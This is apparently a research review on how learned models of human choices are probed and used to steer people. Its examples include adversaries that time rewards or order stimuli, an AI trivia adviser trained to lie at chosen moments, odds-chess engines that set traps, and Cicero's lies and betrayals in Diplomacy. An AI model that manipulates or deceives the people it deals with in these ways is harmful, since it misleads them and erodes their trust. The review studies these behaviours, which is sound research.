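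- **Thinking time.** Suppose players who notice take 12 seconds on average and the others take 5. The forecast should rise from 7.1 seconds to about 12.
- **The reply after a warning.** A separate group of participants would hear "watch out for the fork" before moving. The edited network should predict their moves better than the original does.
- **A new type of position.** A probe and an edit developed on knight forks should also work for pins or back-rank checkmates without retraining.

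Like the goggles test for chimpanzees, the warning creates a situation that past observations don't cover.

To test the error requirement, researchers would look at players who noticed the fork but whom the probe marks as having missed it. Correcting the activations should improve the forecasts of both their moves and their thinking time. A better move forecast alone would be weak evidence, because nearly all of these players defended, so any edit that makes a defence more likely would improve it.

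The three accounts of the network lead to different expectations:

| Step | Frequency account | Weighting account | Blind-spot account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the threat | May fail | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Probe for noticing, with position and rating fixed | No gain over the baseline | No gain over the baseline | Gain, and it separates two threats |
| Edit, then forecast the next move | No specific change | More defences, if the edit strengthens the threat signal | More defences against that threat |
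| Edit, then forecast thinking time | No consistent change | May change, but not by the right amount | Matches players who noticed |
| Edit, then compare with warned players | No better than before | Better only if the size of the push happens to suit | Better without adjustment |
| Probe and edit on new types of threat | Both fail | The edit may work, but the probe fails | Both work |

The blind-spot account would gain support if one edit of a fixed size produced all the expected changes together. No single row would be decisive. For instance, a stronger threat signal might lengthen the predicted thinking time because people think longer in dangerous positions.

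Edits can also push activations outside their normal range, where the network's output may mean little. Zhu and colleagues found that strong steering produced more answers in an invalid format, which partly explains the lower accuracy on true beliefs. Harding suggests keeping edits small and comparing them with random edits of the same size. Another option is to copy activations from a real game in which the player noticed the threat. These values are normal in themselves, but the method assumes that the network was right about that player and that the two games don't differ in any other important way.

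### When the probe finds something else

Herrmann and Levinstein describe how a probe can be accurate and still detect the wrong property. Other researchers had trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently detected some property that coincided with truth only in the original statements.

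In chess, noticing a threat mostly coincides with defending against it. Among 1,000 players in the example, 285 notice and defend, and 630 do neither. Of the other 85, 70 defend by luck and 15 notice but do something else, such as counterattack. A set of 8,000 decisions would contain about 680 of these mismatches. Researchers could test the probe on these cases alone. A probe for noticing should tend to score the players who noticed above the lucky defenders, and a probe for defending should do the opposite.

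Harding accepts that if two properties go together in the training data, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. In ordinary game records, "has not noticed the fork" and "will keep playing as if there were no fork" nearly always go together. They differ when someone warns the player, so the warned group is the most informative part of the test.

### Varying only the opponent's rating

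A second test could start with Maia-2 and existing data. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on extra games between players with unequal ratings. Its 11 rating bands for each player give 121 combinations, but Jiao and colleagues used only the 11 in which the two ratings are equal. When both players are in the lowest band, a predicted mistake could therefore mean that White is likely to miss the threat, or that White may see it and gamble that a weak opponent won't.

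Changing only Black's rating would help distinguish these explanations. It should have little effect on what White sees but may affect the risks White takes. Tang and colleagues suggest that people may play more aggressively against weaker opponents. In their tests, changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22 percent of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6 percent. White's own rating therefore probably explains most of what Jiao and colleagues found.

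Suppose that against a strong opponent, the chance of the mistaken queen move is 30 percent at 1100 and 5 percent at 1900, as in the original fork example. Suppose also that against a weak opponent, a tenth of the players who see the fork play the move anyway. On the blind-spot account, 40 percent of players rated 1100 see the fork, so the chance of the move rises by 4 percentage points. At 1900, 90 percent see it, so the chance rises by 9 points. On a simple weighting account, a weak opponent reduces the weight of the threat by the same amount at every rating.

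| White's rating | Strong opponent | Weak opponent, weighting account | Weak opponent, blind-spot account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 30% | 34% | 34% |
| 1900 | 5% | 6% | 14% |

The forecasts alone would not settle the question, because if strong players do gamble like this, any accurate predictor will reproduce the pattern, including one whose threat weight depends on both ratings together.

Researchers would therefore also need to examine Maia-2's internal activations. With labels from the laboratory study, they could train a probe on these activations to estimate what share of players in each rating band notice a given threat. On the blind-spot account, changing White's rating should change the probe's output, but changing Black's should hardly affect it, even where the predicted move changes. If Maia-2 instead uses only a single weight on the threat, and the probe is measuring that weight,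 changing either rating should change the probe's output.

People may look more carefully when they face a strong opponent, so the laboratory study should assign opponents' ratings at random and measure how much the ratings affect noticing. Even a clear success would apply only to players of a given strength as a group, not to a particular player.

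## Experiments that steer people with learned models of their choices

A program can steer people by using forecasts of their choices, even if nobody has worked out what the forecasts represent. Steering here means influencing a person, not editing a network's activations. Several groups have built such programs and tested them on people in laboratory tasks, a cooperative video game and chess. The programs acted through rewards, moves and quiz answers, and none could hold a conversation.

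### Practising on a simulated person

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used two networks. The first, which they call the learner model, predicts a person's next choice. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it keeps a short list of numbers, its internal state, and updates the list after every trial based on what the person just did, what reward they got and what is on the screen. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already used such networks to predict the choices of people with depression and of healthy volunteers.

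The second network, the adversary, controls part of the task, such as which choices earn a reward. It learns by trial and error which of its decisions push the learner model towards a chosen behaviour, while the learner model's weights stay fixed. The adversaries trained for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have taken far too long with people. When a person does the task, the learner model tracks their choices and passes its internal state to the adversary, which uses it to decide what happens next.

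A weakness of the method is that the learner model trains on data from people who did the task without an adversary, and the adversary may lead it into situations those people never encountered. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the learner models small to reduce this risk, using three to ten units for the human tasks.

### Equal rewards, unequal choices

The first task is a two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times, and sees a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for none. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square would give a reward if chosen. Its goal is to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 choices.

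Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 chose the target 70 percent of the time on average, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. The learner model chose it 76.4 percent of the time in simulations.

The adversary steers people by timing the rewards. People never find out whether the square they didn't choose held a reward, so the adversary can "burn" the non-target square's rewards by placing them when the person is unlikely to choose it. In simulations, it also rewarded the target heavily at the start and then only occasionally, to save rewards while the preference lasted. If the simulated person strayed, it rewarded the target more often for a few trials. One simulated person tended to try the non-target square, get nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary placed a reward on the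 non-target square just after each such attempt, when the simulated person had already returned to the target.

To see how much the timing of rewards can matter, suppose a person chooses the target with probability 90 percent on half of the trials and 50 percent on the rest, and the adversary places all its rewards on the 90 percent trials.

| | Target | Other square |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards placed | 25 | 25 |
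| Average number of times chosen | 70 | 30 |
| Average number of rewards received | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of choices rewarded | 32% | 8% |

This person would have good evidence for the false belief that the target gives rewards more often. They would also earn 25 rewards on average, the same as someone choosing at random. So the experiment is evidence of control over people's choices, but not necessarily of harm to them.

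Dezfouli and colleagues also tried the method on simulated learners that follow a textbook rule called Q-learning. Such a learner keeps an estimate $Q$ of how well each square pays, and after each choice moves the estimate for the chosen square towards the outcome $r$, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

$$Q \leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(r-Q)$$

A larger $\alpha$ means faster learning. The adversary had a learner model fitted to the choices of 1,000 such learners, but not the rule, and it got them to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time. Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein achieved a similar result in 2019 using the rule itself.

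The tactics did not transfer well between the two learners. The adversary trained for people reached only 55.2 percent against Q-learning, and the one trained for Q-learning reached 58.1 percent against the learner model of people. Q-learning, a standard theory of learning, was therefore a much worse basis for influencing people than a network fitted to human choices. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used simulated people, and the adversary trained for people was trained on the same simulation.

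### More mistakes and larger investments

In the second task, people press the space bar when they see a common "go" shape and hold back when they see a rare "no-go" shape. The adversary controlled only the order of 350 shapes, 10 percent of which were no-go. It received no information about the person's responses, either directly or through the learner model's state.

The 139 people who faced the adversary still made more errors, averaging 11.7 compared with 9.5 for the 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone in either group who made 32 or more errors. The adversary spread the no-go shapes over the whole task but put more of them towards the end, when people in the training data were more likely to press by mistake. Putting them all at the end would probably have backfired, since people would only have needed to stay alert for a short time.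 The effect is small, but it shows that a program can exploit a general pattern in people's lapses without a model of the individual.

In the third task, which involves trust, a person receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and decides how much to invest. The experimenter triples the investment and gives it to the adversary, which returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. The learner model trained on the choices of 232 people whose partner returned random amounts. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment.

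Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It made large repayments at first, cut them sharply later and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75 percent to encourage them. It earned significantly more than the random partner did. A second adversary, trained by the same method to equalize total earnings and tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the two sides than either the random partner or the first adversary.

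The random partner is easy to beat, however, because it gives back half of the money on average. A fixed rule, such as returning a quarter each time until the end and then nothing, might also have beaten it. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the selfish adversary's profit came from modelling people.

### What the internal state tracks

The learner model's internal state comes closer to describing an individual than a chess rating does. It differs between people with different histories, changes after every trial and affects how the adversary responds to the person. It could therefore count as a model of the person's mental state.

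The case is strongest for the simulated Q-learners. Their choices depend on two estimates, one of the reward from each square, so a network that predicted those choices perfectly would have to track something equivalent to the estimates, just as an ideal poker predictor has to track the probability of a king. One could reasonably call the estimates beliefs about the squares. However, Dezfouli and colleagues did not probe the learner model for these estimates.

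With people, nobody knows what the network's state would have to match. Someone who keeps choosing the left square may believe it gives more reward, like it, or be repeating whatever worked last time. As with awareness and style in chess, predicting choices doesn't require the network to distinguish these cases if they lead to the same choices.

The adversary can burn rewards without a variable for what the person has failed to see, although this strategy looks more like reasoning about another mind, as if the adversary knew that the person had missed the hidden rewards. Its inputs include the number of rewards it has placed on each square and the learner model's state, so it has information about both the real schedule and the person's current preference. The learner model receives only the reward for the square the person chose, so a hidden reward cannot change its forecasts. The adversary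 only has to learn that rewards on the unchosen square use up the quota without affecting later choices.

Researchers could also stop the task and ask people which square is rewarded more often. If the model's internal state predicted their answers better than its forecast of their next choice did, the state would contain something more like a belief. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* instead trains a recurrent network on artificial learners with known parameters, such as the speed of learning, and then uses it to estimate those parameters for people from trial to trial. These estimates have a clear meaning within a theory of learning, but the theory may not describe people accurately. On present evidence, the learner model's state is best described as a summary of someone's past behaviour that helps predict their actions.

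*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to GPT-4 and other language models of that time instead of people. Most of these models were more rigid than people and tended to settle on one option once it had produced a reward.

### A network small enough to inspect

In the 2026 conference paper *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted recurrent networks with only four units to people's choices in bandit and go/no-go tasks. With so few units, they could work out the network's fixed points. A fixed point is a value at which the network's preference stays the same if an event keeps repeating, such as when a person repeatedly chooses one square and gets nothing.

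In the bandit task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option moved from −0.24 without an adversary to +1.11 with one, or from 44 to 75 percent when read as log odds. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not change significantly. This pattern fits one of the tactics that Dezfouli and colleagues saw in their simulations, in which the preference for the target lasted through a run of unrewarded trials. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for no-go shapes moved from −2.81 to +1.32, or from about 6 to 79 percent. Fixed points apply only if one event repeats indefinitely, and no-go shapes are normally rare, so these percentages are not the rates at which people behaved.

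George and colleagues interpret the results differently in two versions of the paper's abstract. In one, they write that adversaries "reshape the entire attractor landscape". In the other, they write that adversaries change only particular components, which fits the bandit result better.

They also report that people's fixed points before the manipulation predict their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. About 36 percent of people resisted, and these people had initially been nearly indifferent between the options. If susceptibility means the change from the starting value, part of this relationship is automatic. For example, if the adversary had brought everyone to the same final value, those who started lowest would have changed most, and the slope would have been exactly −1.

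George and colleagues propose auditing online services by fitting such a network to each user's behaviour and flagging unusual drift. This might detect a change in how a user responds to rewards, but it would not by itself show that somebody caused the change on purpose, because people's tastes and circumstances change too.

### A theory of trust and a fitted model

The adversaries described so far had no explicit variable for trust or belief. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared an attacker with such a variable to one that used a fitted network. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI adviser. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the adviser's answer, discussed the question and then divided "influence points" among themselves and the adviser. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, then saw the correct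 answer.

For the first ten rounds, the adviser was right 75 percent of the time. In the last 15, it chose when to help and when to lie in order to damage the team's score. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer given by the team member with the best record so far.

One version of the adviser used a model of trust adapted from earlier psychological work. After $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures by a teammate, a person's average trust in that teammate is

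$$\frac{1+w_s n_s}{2+w_s n_s+w_f n_f}$$

where $w_s$ and $w_f$ are the weights the person gives to successes and failures. (The full model then scales each person's trust in all teammates to add up to one.) For example, if failures count double, with $w_s=1$ and $w_f=2$, trust in an adviser with eight successes and two failures is 64 percent. One lie lowers it to 56 percent, and the adviser then needs four right answers to restore it. An attacker therefore has to weigh the damage from each lie against the influence it loses.

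The other version used a small neural network to predict directly how people would divide their points. Its inputs were the round number, who was right in the current round and how often each teammate had been right in the last five.

The 13 teams that faced the adviser with the fitted network scored significantly lower than in the rounds before the attack (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the adviser with the trust model also scored lower, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05). However, the two attackers differed in several ways besides their models, so the result may not mean that a model of people's choices is more dangerous than a model of their minds.

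| | Trust model | Fitted network |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise the expected loss compared with having no adviser, with an extra penalty based on the ratio of right to wrong answers | Minimise the team's expected score |
| Planning | The whole game | Five rounds ahead |
| Record of past answers | All rounds | Last five rounds |
| Prediction of how people divide their points | Worse than assuming equal shares | Best of the models tested |

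The last row matters most, because an attacker that predicts people's trust worse than a naive guess of equal shares is likely to choose bad moments to lie, whatever its model represents. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that their trust model was too simple because it ignored people's biases. The result therefore counts against this particular theory of trust, but not against using a variable for trust. A fairer test would give both attackers the same objective and planning method, and would use a trust model that predicts about as well as the network. It would also include an adviser that lies equally often but at random moments, because wrong advice can hurt a team even when no strategy guides it.

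Neither model used what the students said to each other, either. Musaffar and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the record of right and wrong answers and asked it to divide the points. It did noticeably better when it could also read the team's chat. The chat evidently contained clues about who was right that the record lacked, such as how sure people were.

### Influence learned from recorded play

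Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found an advantage in giving an agent a separate representation of the other person. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen, cook soup and deliver it. Their agents learned from recordings of people playing together, without practising on people or in a simulator. This method, offline reinforcement learning, estimates from the recordings which actions eventually lead to more reward.

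In the first study, soup earned double the reward if the human partner delivered it or if it contained only tomatoes, depending on the kitchen. The recordings came from people with other goals, and Hong and colleagues report that none showed a successful attempt to influence a partner in the new tasks. Some showed a player putting down a plate picked up by mistake, and others showed a player picking up a plate that happened to be nearby. The agent combined these two behaviors by leaving a plate near its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup.

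The agents played with ten people and earned more than agents that imitated the recordings. Rewards were much higher in the last 100 steps of each game than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that coordination improved. Some increase would be likely anyway, because each game starts with empty pots and no soup ready to deliver.

The second study again doubled the reward for tomato soup, this time in kitchens where players could get in each other's way. The best strategy was to block the partner's path to the onions, but only if the partner was heading for them. Hong and colleagues compared three versions of the agent with the same ten people:

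- The plain version used only the current state of the kitchen.
- The memory version also used recent events.
- The latent-strategy version used the same recent events, but first compressed them into a few numbers meant to represent the partner's current strategy. It learned these numbers by predicting what would happen next in the kitchen, and its training discouraged them from changing abruptly.

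The memory version scored far higher than the plain one, and the latent-strategy version scored noticeably higher than both. But with a scripted partner that always picked up onions, all the agents did about equally well. This is good evidence that the better agents succeeded by changing what people did and not just by cooking more efficiently themselves.

Since the memory and latent-strategy versions had the same information, the difference must come from how they learned to use it. Hong and colleagues suggest that it helps to learn how the partner behaves separately from how to influence them. This is a practical reason to give a program a latent variable for the other person. The variable changes during a game, as a plan or goal would, but no one labelled it or checked it against what the partners intended. It might encode "wants onions" or only "has been walking left", and the agent could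 use either to decide when to block the way.

### Chess programs that play for mistakes

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. A perfect opponent should then win, so a program that gives odds can usually succeed only if its human opponent makes mistakes.

An ordinary engine handles this badly because it assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. A program that plays for mistakes should instead value a move $m$ by averaging over the replies $r$ that a person might choose:

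$$V(m)=\sum_r P(r\mid m)\,V(m,r)$$

Suppose a program can choose between a quiet move, which gives it a 5 percent chance of winning, and a trap, which gives it a 60 percent chance if the person falls for it and 1 percent if not. If 30 percent of people fall for it, the trap gives the program a 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 19 percent, chance of winning. An engine that assumes the best reply would rate the trap at 1 percent and play the quiet move. The calculation requires knowing how many people fall for the trap, but not why. In the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman makes a similar point about a real game. He says that giving up a rook was like resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might miss the brilliant checkmate that another losing move allowed.

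Versions of Leela Chess Zero now play very well in odds games, where they start with fewer pieces than their opponent. The first versions used normal networks with a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume a weaker opponent. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), their play got much worse as the handicap grew, and the network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the solution, which was to train the network further on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play. The new version scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move.

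A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that these imitators were Maia networks, and that Leela does not use Maia during a game. If so, what Leela has learned about human error is built into how it evaluates positions, and it rates a position highly if human-like opponents tended to make mistakes there. The post notes that Leela learned from a model of people in general and does not adapt to individual opponents, though it could in principle study someone's past games.

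Tree search causes a problem here, as it did for Maia. With a longer search, Leela finds the refutation of its own trap and no longer plays it. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solves this by treating the two sides differently. At each of the opponent's turns, the search explores replies normally for a set number of visits, then keeps choosing replies in the same proportions, however bad they turn out to be. For example, if the limit is 40 visits and 14 of them went to a losing reply, the search keeps choosing that reply 35 percent of the time. Leela can still search its own moves to any depth.

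Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed computer opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Against people online, the change added about 150 Elo points, enough to raise an even score to about 70 percent. The frozen proportions are a crude model of a person because they come from cutting Leela's own search short, not from human games or information about what the opponent has noticed.

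Even very strong players now struggle against these programs. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost a blitz match 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. In a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela played slow games without one of its rooks against players up to international master level, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) attributes the wins to complicated positions in which people eventually overlooked something. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97 percent.

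Some of this success comes from Leela's general strength and its opponents' time pressure, not from a good model of people. Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2321 in Jerusalem and 2909 in blitz against leading grandmasters, and Leela Chess Zero estimates that human play differs in quality by about 600 points between the two speeds. The Jerusalem games also showed a drawback of using one model for everybody. Leela assumes an opponent good enough to score 50 percent at the given odds, so it often accepts an early draw against weaker players who would probably have made mistakes later.

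People can also learn to resist this steering. In March 2026, Kaufman offered a prize to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14, after losing more than he won on his first day. Xiong said that playing many very fast games against the queen-odds version had helped. Leela's weights did not change as he played, so he could study how it played while it continued to treat him as an average person.

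### What the successful programs relied on

In these experiments, a model of choices was enough to shift people's preferences, cause extra errors, obtain money and win games from lost positions. All of these effects depended on people making repeated choices. On the first trial of the bandit task, the learner model has no information about the person, and the adversary must build up a preference for the target square before it can hide rewards on the other one. The selfish partner in the trust game profited by being generous in early rounds, which would have been pointless in a single round. After Leela gave its queen for a knight, its opponents needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it and could make a mistake on any of them.

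Control of feedback also made a large difference. People learned about the two squares only from the adversary, and they could not check what reward the unchosen square would have given. The trivia adviser had no such control, because the team saw the right answer after every round. Teams gave its answers fewer and fewer points as the lies added up, though by then they had already lost points. Musaffar and colleagues expect the damage to be worse where people get no immediate feedback. But their attacker also needs quick feedback on who was right, so it would be harder to use there.

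Finally, each program worked within a fixed task, with a short list of possible actions and training data from the same or a very similar game. Hong's agents handled new goals, but in a familiar game with the same six actions. If an experimenter stopped the bandit task halfway and told people that both squares carry 25 rewards, many would probably change how they choose. As with the fork warning, the learner model has no input for the announcement, so the adversary would keep hiding rewards as if the person had not heard it.

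## Negotiation and deception in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, a program can influence people by talking to them. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. An attack on an occupied region fails unless it has more support than the defence. Players can order their units to support someone else's, so they need allies to make progress. No promise is binding, and players often lie.

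In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy as well as strong human players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Language models have improved greatly since, but Cicero is still a useful case because its designers explained in detail how it turned forecasts into messages.

### From forecasts to messages

In Cicero, a language model writes the messages and a planner chooses the orders. The planner gives the language model an "intent", which consists of the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders the message should encourage the recipient to give. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the language model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

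To train the language model, the researchers needed an intent for each of nearly 13 million messages from human games. The records did not include the players' intentions, so the researchers trained another network to predict orders from the conversation. They then labelled each message with the orders the two players would most likely give if they stopped talking at that point. An intent is therefore a set of planned or predicted actions, with no separate variable for a goal or a belief.

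Cicero forecasts other players' orders in two steps. A network trained on human games first predicts them from the board and the conversation, much as a human-move predictor does. The planner then shifts the probabilities towards orders that would benefit the player who gives them:

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is the first network's probability for the orders $a$, $Q(a)$ is the share of the final score the player can expect from them, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the forecast follows the first network. Suppose England promises to withdraw, and the first network gives an attack a probability of 20 percent. The forecast rises to 40 percent if attacking would gain England an extra share of the score equal to $\lambda$, and to 83 percent if the gain would be $3\lambda$. Cicero therefore accounts for possible broken promises without estimating whether a message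 is a lie.

Cicero proposes the orders that help it most among those the recipient is reasonably likely to give. It then filters the messages that the language model writes. One filter compares eight candidate messages and discards the three with the lowest ratings, but it runs only when the choice between them matters enough, which is about 15 percent of the time. It rates a message by averaging Cicero's expected share of the score over the orders the recipient might give in response, weighted by their likelihood, much as a trap-setting chess program rates a move. In an invented example, Cicero plans a surprise attack that is worth 22 percent of the score if England leaves its coast open and 14 percent if England defends it. If England defends 30 percent of the time after a friendly message and 60 percent of the time after a curt one, the friendly message is worth 19.6 percent and the curt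 one 17.2 percent.

Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's own planned orders seem less likely. It should stop Cicero from writing "I won't attack you" just before an attack, but in a small test it caught only 65 percent of the messages that contradicted the plan. It does not make Cicero reveal an attack, and the first filter is partly meant to keep such plans secret.

### What England could expect

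Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero works by "inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations". In their technical description, these beliefs and intentions are mostly probabilities of orders. They also say that the first filter lets messages affect outcomes "only through beliefs", but the filter calculates how a message changes the recipient's likely orders.

One part of the planner comes close to representing what another player believes. Suppose Cicero plays France and has secretly agreed with Germany to attack England. England has not seen that conversation, so Cicero leaves it out when forecasting England's orders. It uses only the talks between France and England to estimate what both countries might do, then works out how each would respond to the other. The simulated England therefore responds to what England could expect from France, which may differ from France's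 actual plan. Cicero's forecast thus relies on a rough stand-in for a false belief.

Cicero's stand-in for a model of other players' beliefs is limited because its designers created it by controlling which messages go into each calculation. Cicero has no separate variable for whether a particular player trusts France or has guessed the plan. These beliefs are reflected only as far as the conversation and recent moves change its forecast of orders. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero considers how a message affects the current turn but not how it affects the relationship later. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* overstates the limitation by describing Cicero as hiding information without an explicit model of the opponent, since Cicero explicitly models each opponent's orders.

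### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8 percent of the score, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who played more than one game. Nobody told the opponents during the games that they were facing a program, and only one mentioned a suspicion afterwards.

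Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes one of them, Mike Lewis, as saying that Cicero was designed "to never intentionally backstab". Lewis explained that its messages match its current plans, but that those plans sometimes change. Their colleague Andrew Goff wrote from Meta's MetaAI_Official account on Reddit that Cicero "lied" only by accident.

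Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, a survey that the journal *Patterns* published in 2024, disagreed after reading the game transcripts. They give three kinds of example:

- **Premeditated deception.** As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany that they could attack.
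- **Betrayal.** Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- **A false excuse.** After a ten-minute breakdown, Cicero explained its absence by writing that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The betrayals follow from how Cicero chooses its final orders. It picks the orders with the highest value of

$$u(a)+0.003\log\tau(a)$$

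where $u(a)$ is Cicero's expected share of the score and $\tau(a)$ is now the probability that a person in Cicero's position would give those orders after the same conversation. Suppose this probability is 90 percent for keeping a promise and 5 percent for attacking. Cicero then attacks if this would raise its expected share of the score by more than 0.9 percentage points. So Cicero can mean a promise when it sends it, in the sense that the promise matches its plan, and still break it for a small gain.

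Cicero probably produced the false excuse by imitating people. Intents contain only orders, so they give the language model no information about whether Cicero has a girlfriend. Bakhtin and colleagues knew that Cicero made up details about its personal life, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The excuse may have made Cicero seem more human, as Park and colleagues suggest, but Cicero did not need to predict how the other player would react to produce it.

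The North Sea example is the hardest to explain as an accident. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its plan, because it had arranged the attack with Germany before it reassured England. This is a strong point against Goff's account, but the transcript does not show what happened inside the program. Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so it could have dropped the attack and then returned to it. Or the planned attack may never have changed, and the language model may have produced a reassurance that the filters missed, since an intent cannot express a promise about what Cicero would do if someone else invaded. Cicero's intents when it wrote to England would help distinguish between these explanations.

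Park and colleagues do not need to settle this, because they define deception by systematic behaviour that creates false beliefs, not by what the program believes or wants. Lewis and Goff were talking about whether each message matched the current plan. Both sides can therefore be right about most of the examples. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that the original paper mentioned no misbehaviour. The original paper does say that some messages "contradicted its plans", but it treats them as errors and does not discuss whether they misled anyone.

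### Cicero's persuasion compared with people's

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how effective Cicero's messages were. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and several copies of Cicero, and told the people that some opponents were programs. The players entered their planned orders before negotiating. The researchers counted persuasion as successful when a player made a move that another player had suggested and that was not in the original plan.

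| Sender and recipient | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. To measure how much its messages help, the researchers ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication gained a copy only about 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres. Cicero seems to win mainly through tactics, though messages may matter more against people than against copies of itself.

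People thought 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. But the researchers' software found broken promises of specific actions in only 0.8 percent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2 percent of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of their messages to each other. These rates are rough, because about half of the software's detections were wrong and it could not recognise the betrayal of a general alliance. People also missed most of each other's lies, spotting only five of the 45 messages that the senders had marked as lies.

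Cicero may have been less persuasive than human players for reasons other than a weaker model of other minds. The players knew programs were taking part and became good at identifying them, which may have made them less willing to cooperate. Cicero also couldn't plan an alliance over several turns, which is an important part of how good players win trust.

### Language models in games of hidden roles

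More recent programs often use a general language model for both talking and planning. This did not immediately help in Diplomacy. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested two models that are now old, and found that OpenAI's o1 did much worse when it could negotiate than when it could only give orders, while DeepSeek-R1 did not do significantly worse.

Much of the later work uses Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves kill a player each night, and each day the survivors discuss who the werewolves are and vote to eliminate a suspect. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites a test called WOLF, in which language models playing werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 percent of their turns. The other players judged statements correctly about 52 percent of the time. The test relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they were lying. A werewolf can also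 lie just by denying its role, which takes no insight into what the others believe.

Several studies give players better estimates of who has which role. In *CaM-Wolf*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to infer roles from what players say and do, and penalized it for citing evidence that did not affect its conclusion. Against ordinary agents built on the language model Qwen2.5-72B, it won 52 percent of games as the villagers and 88 percent as the werewolves. When ordinary Qwen agents played both sides, the villagers won 24 percent and the werewolves 76 percent. With 50 games per setting, the improvement for villagers is clear, but the smaller one for werewolves could be chance.

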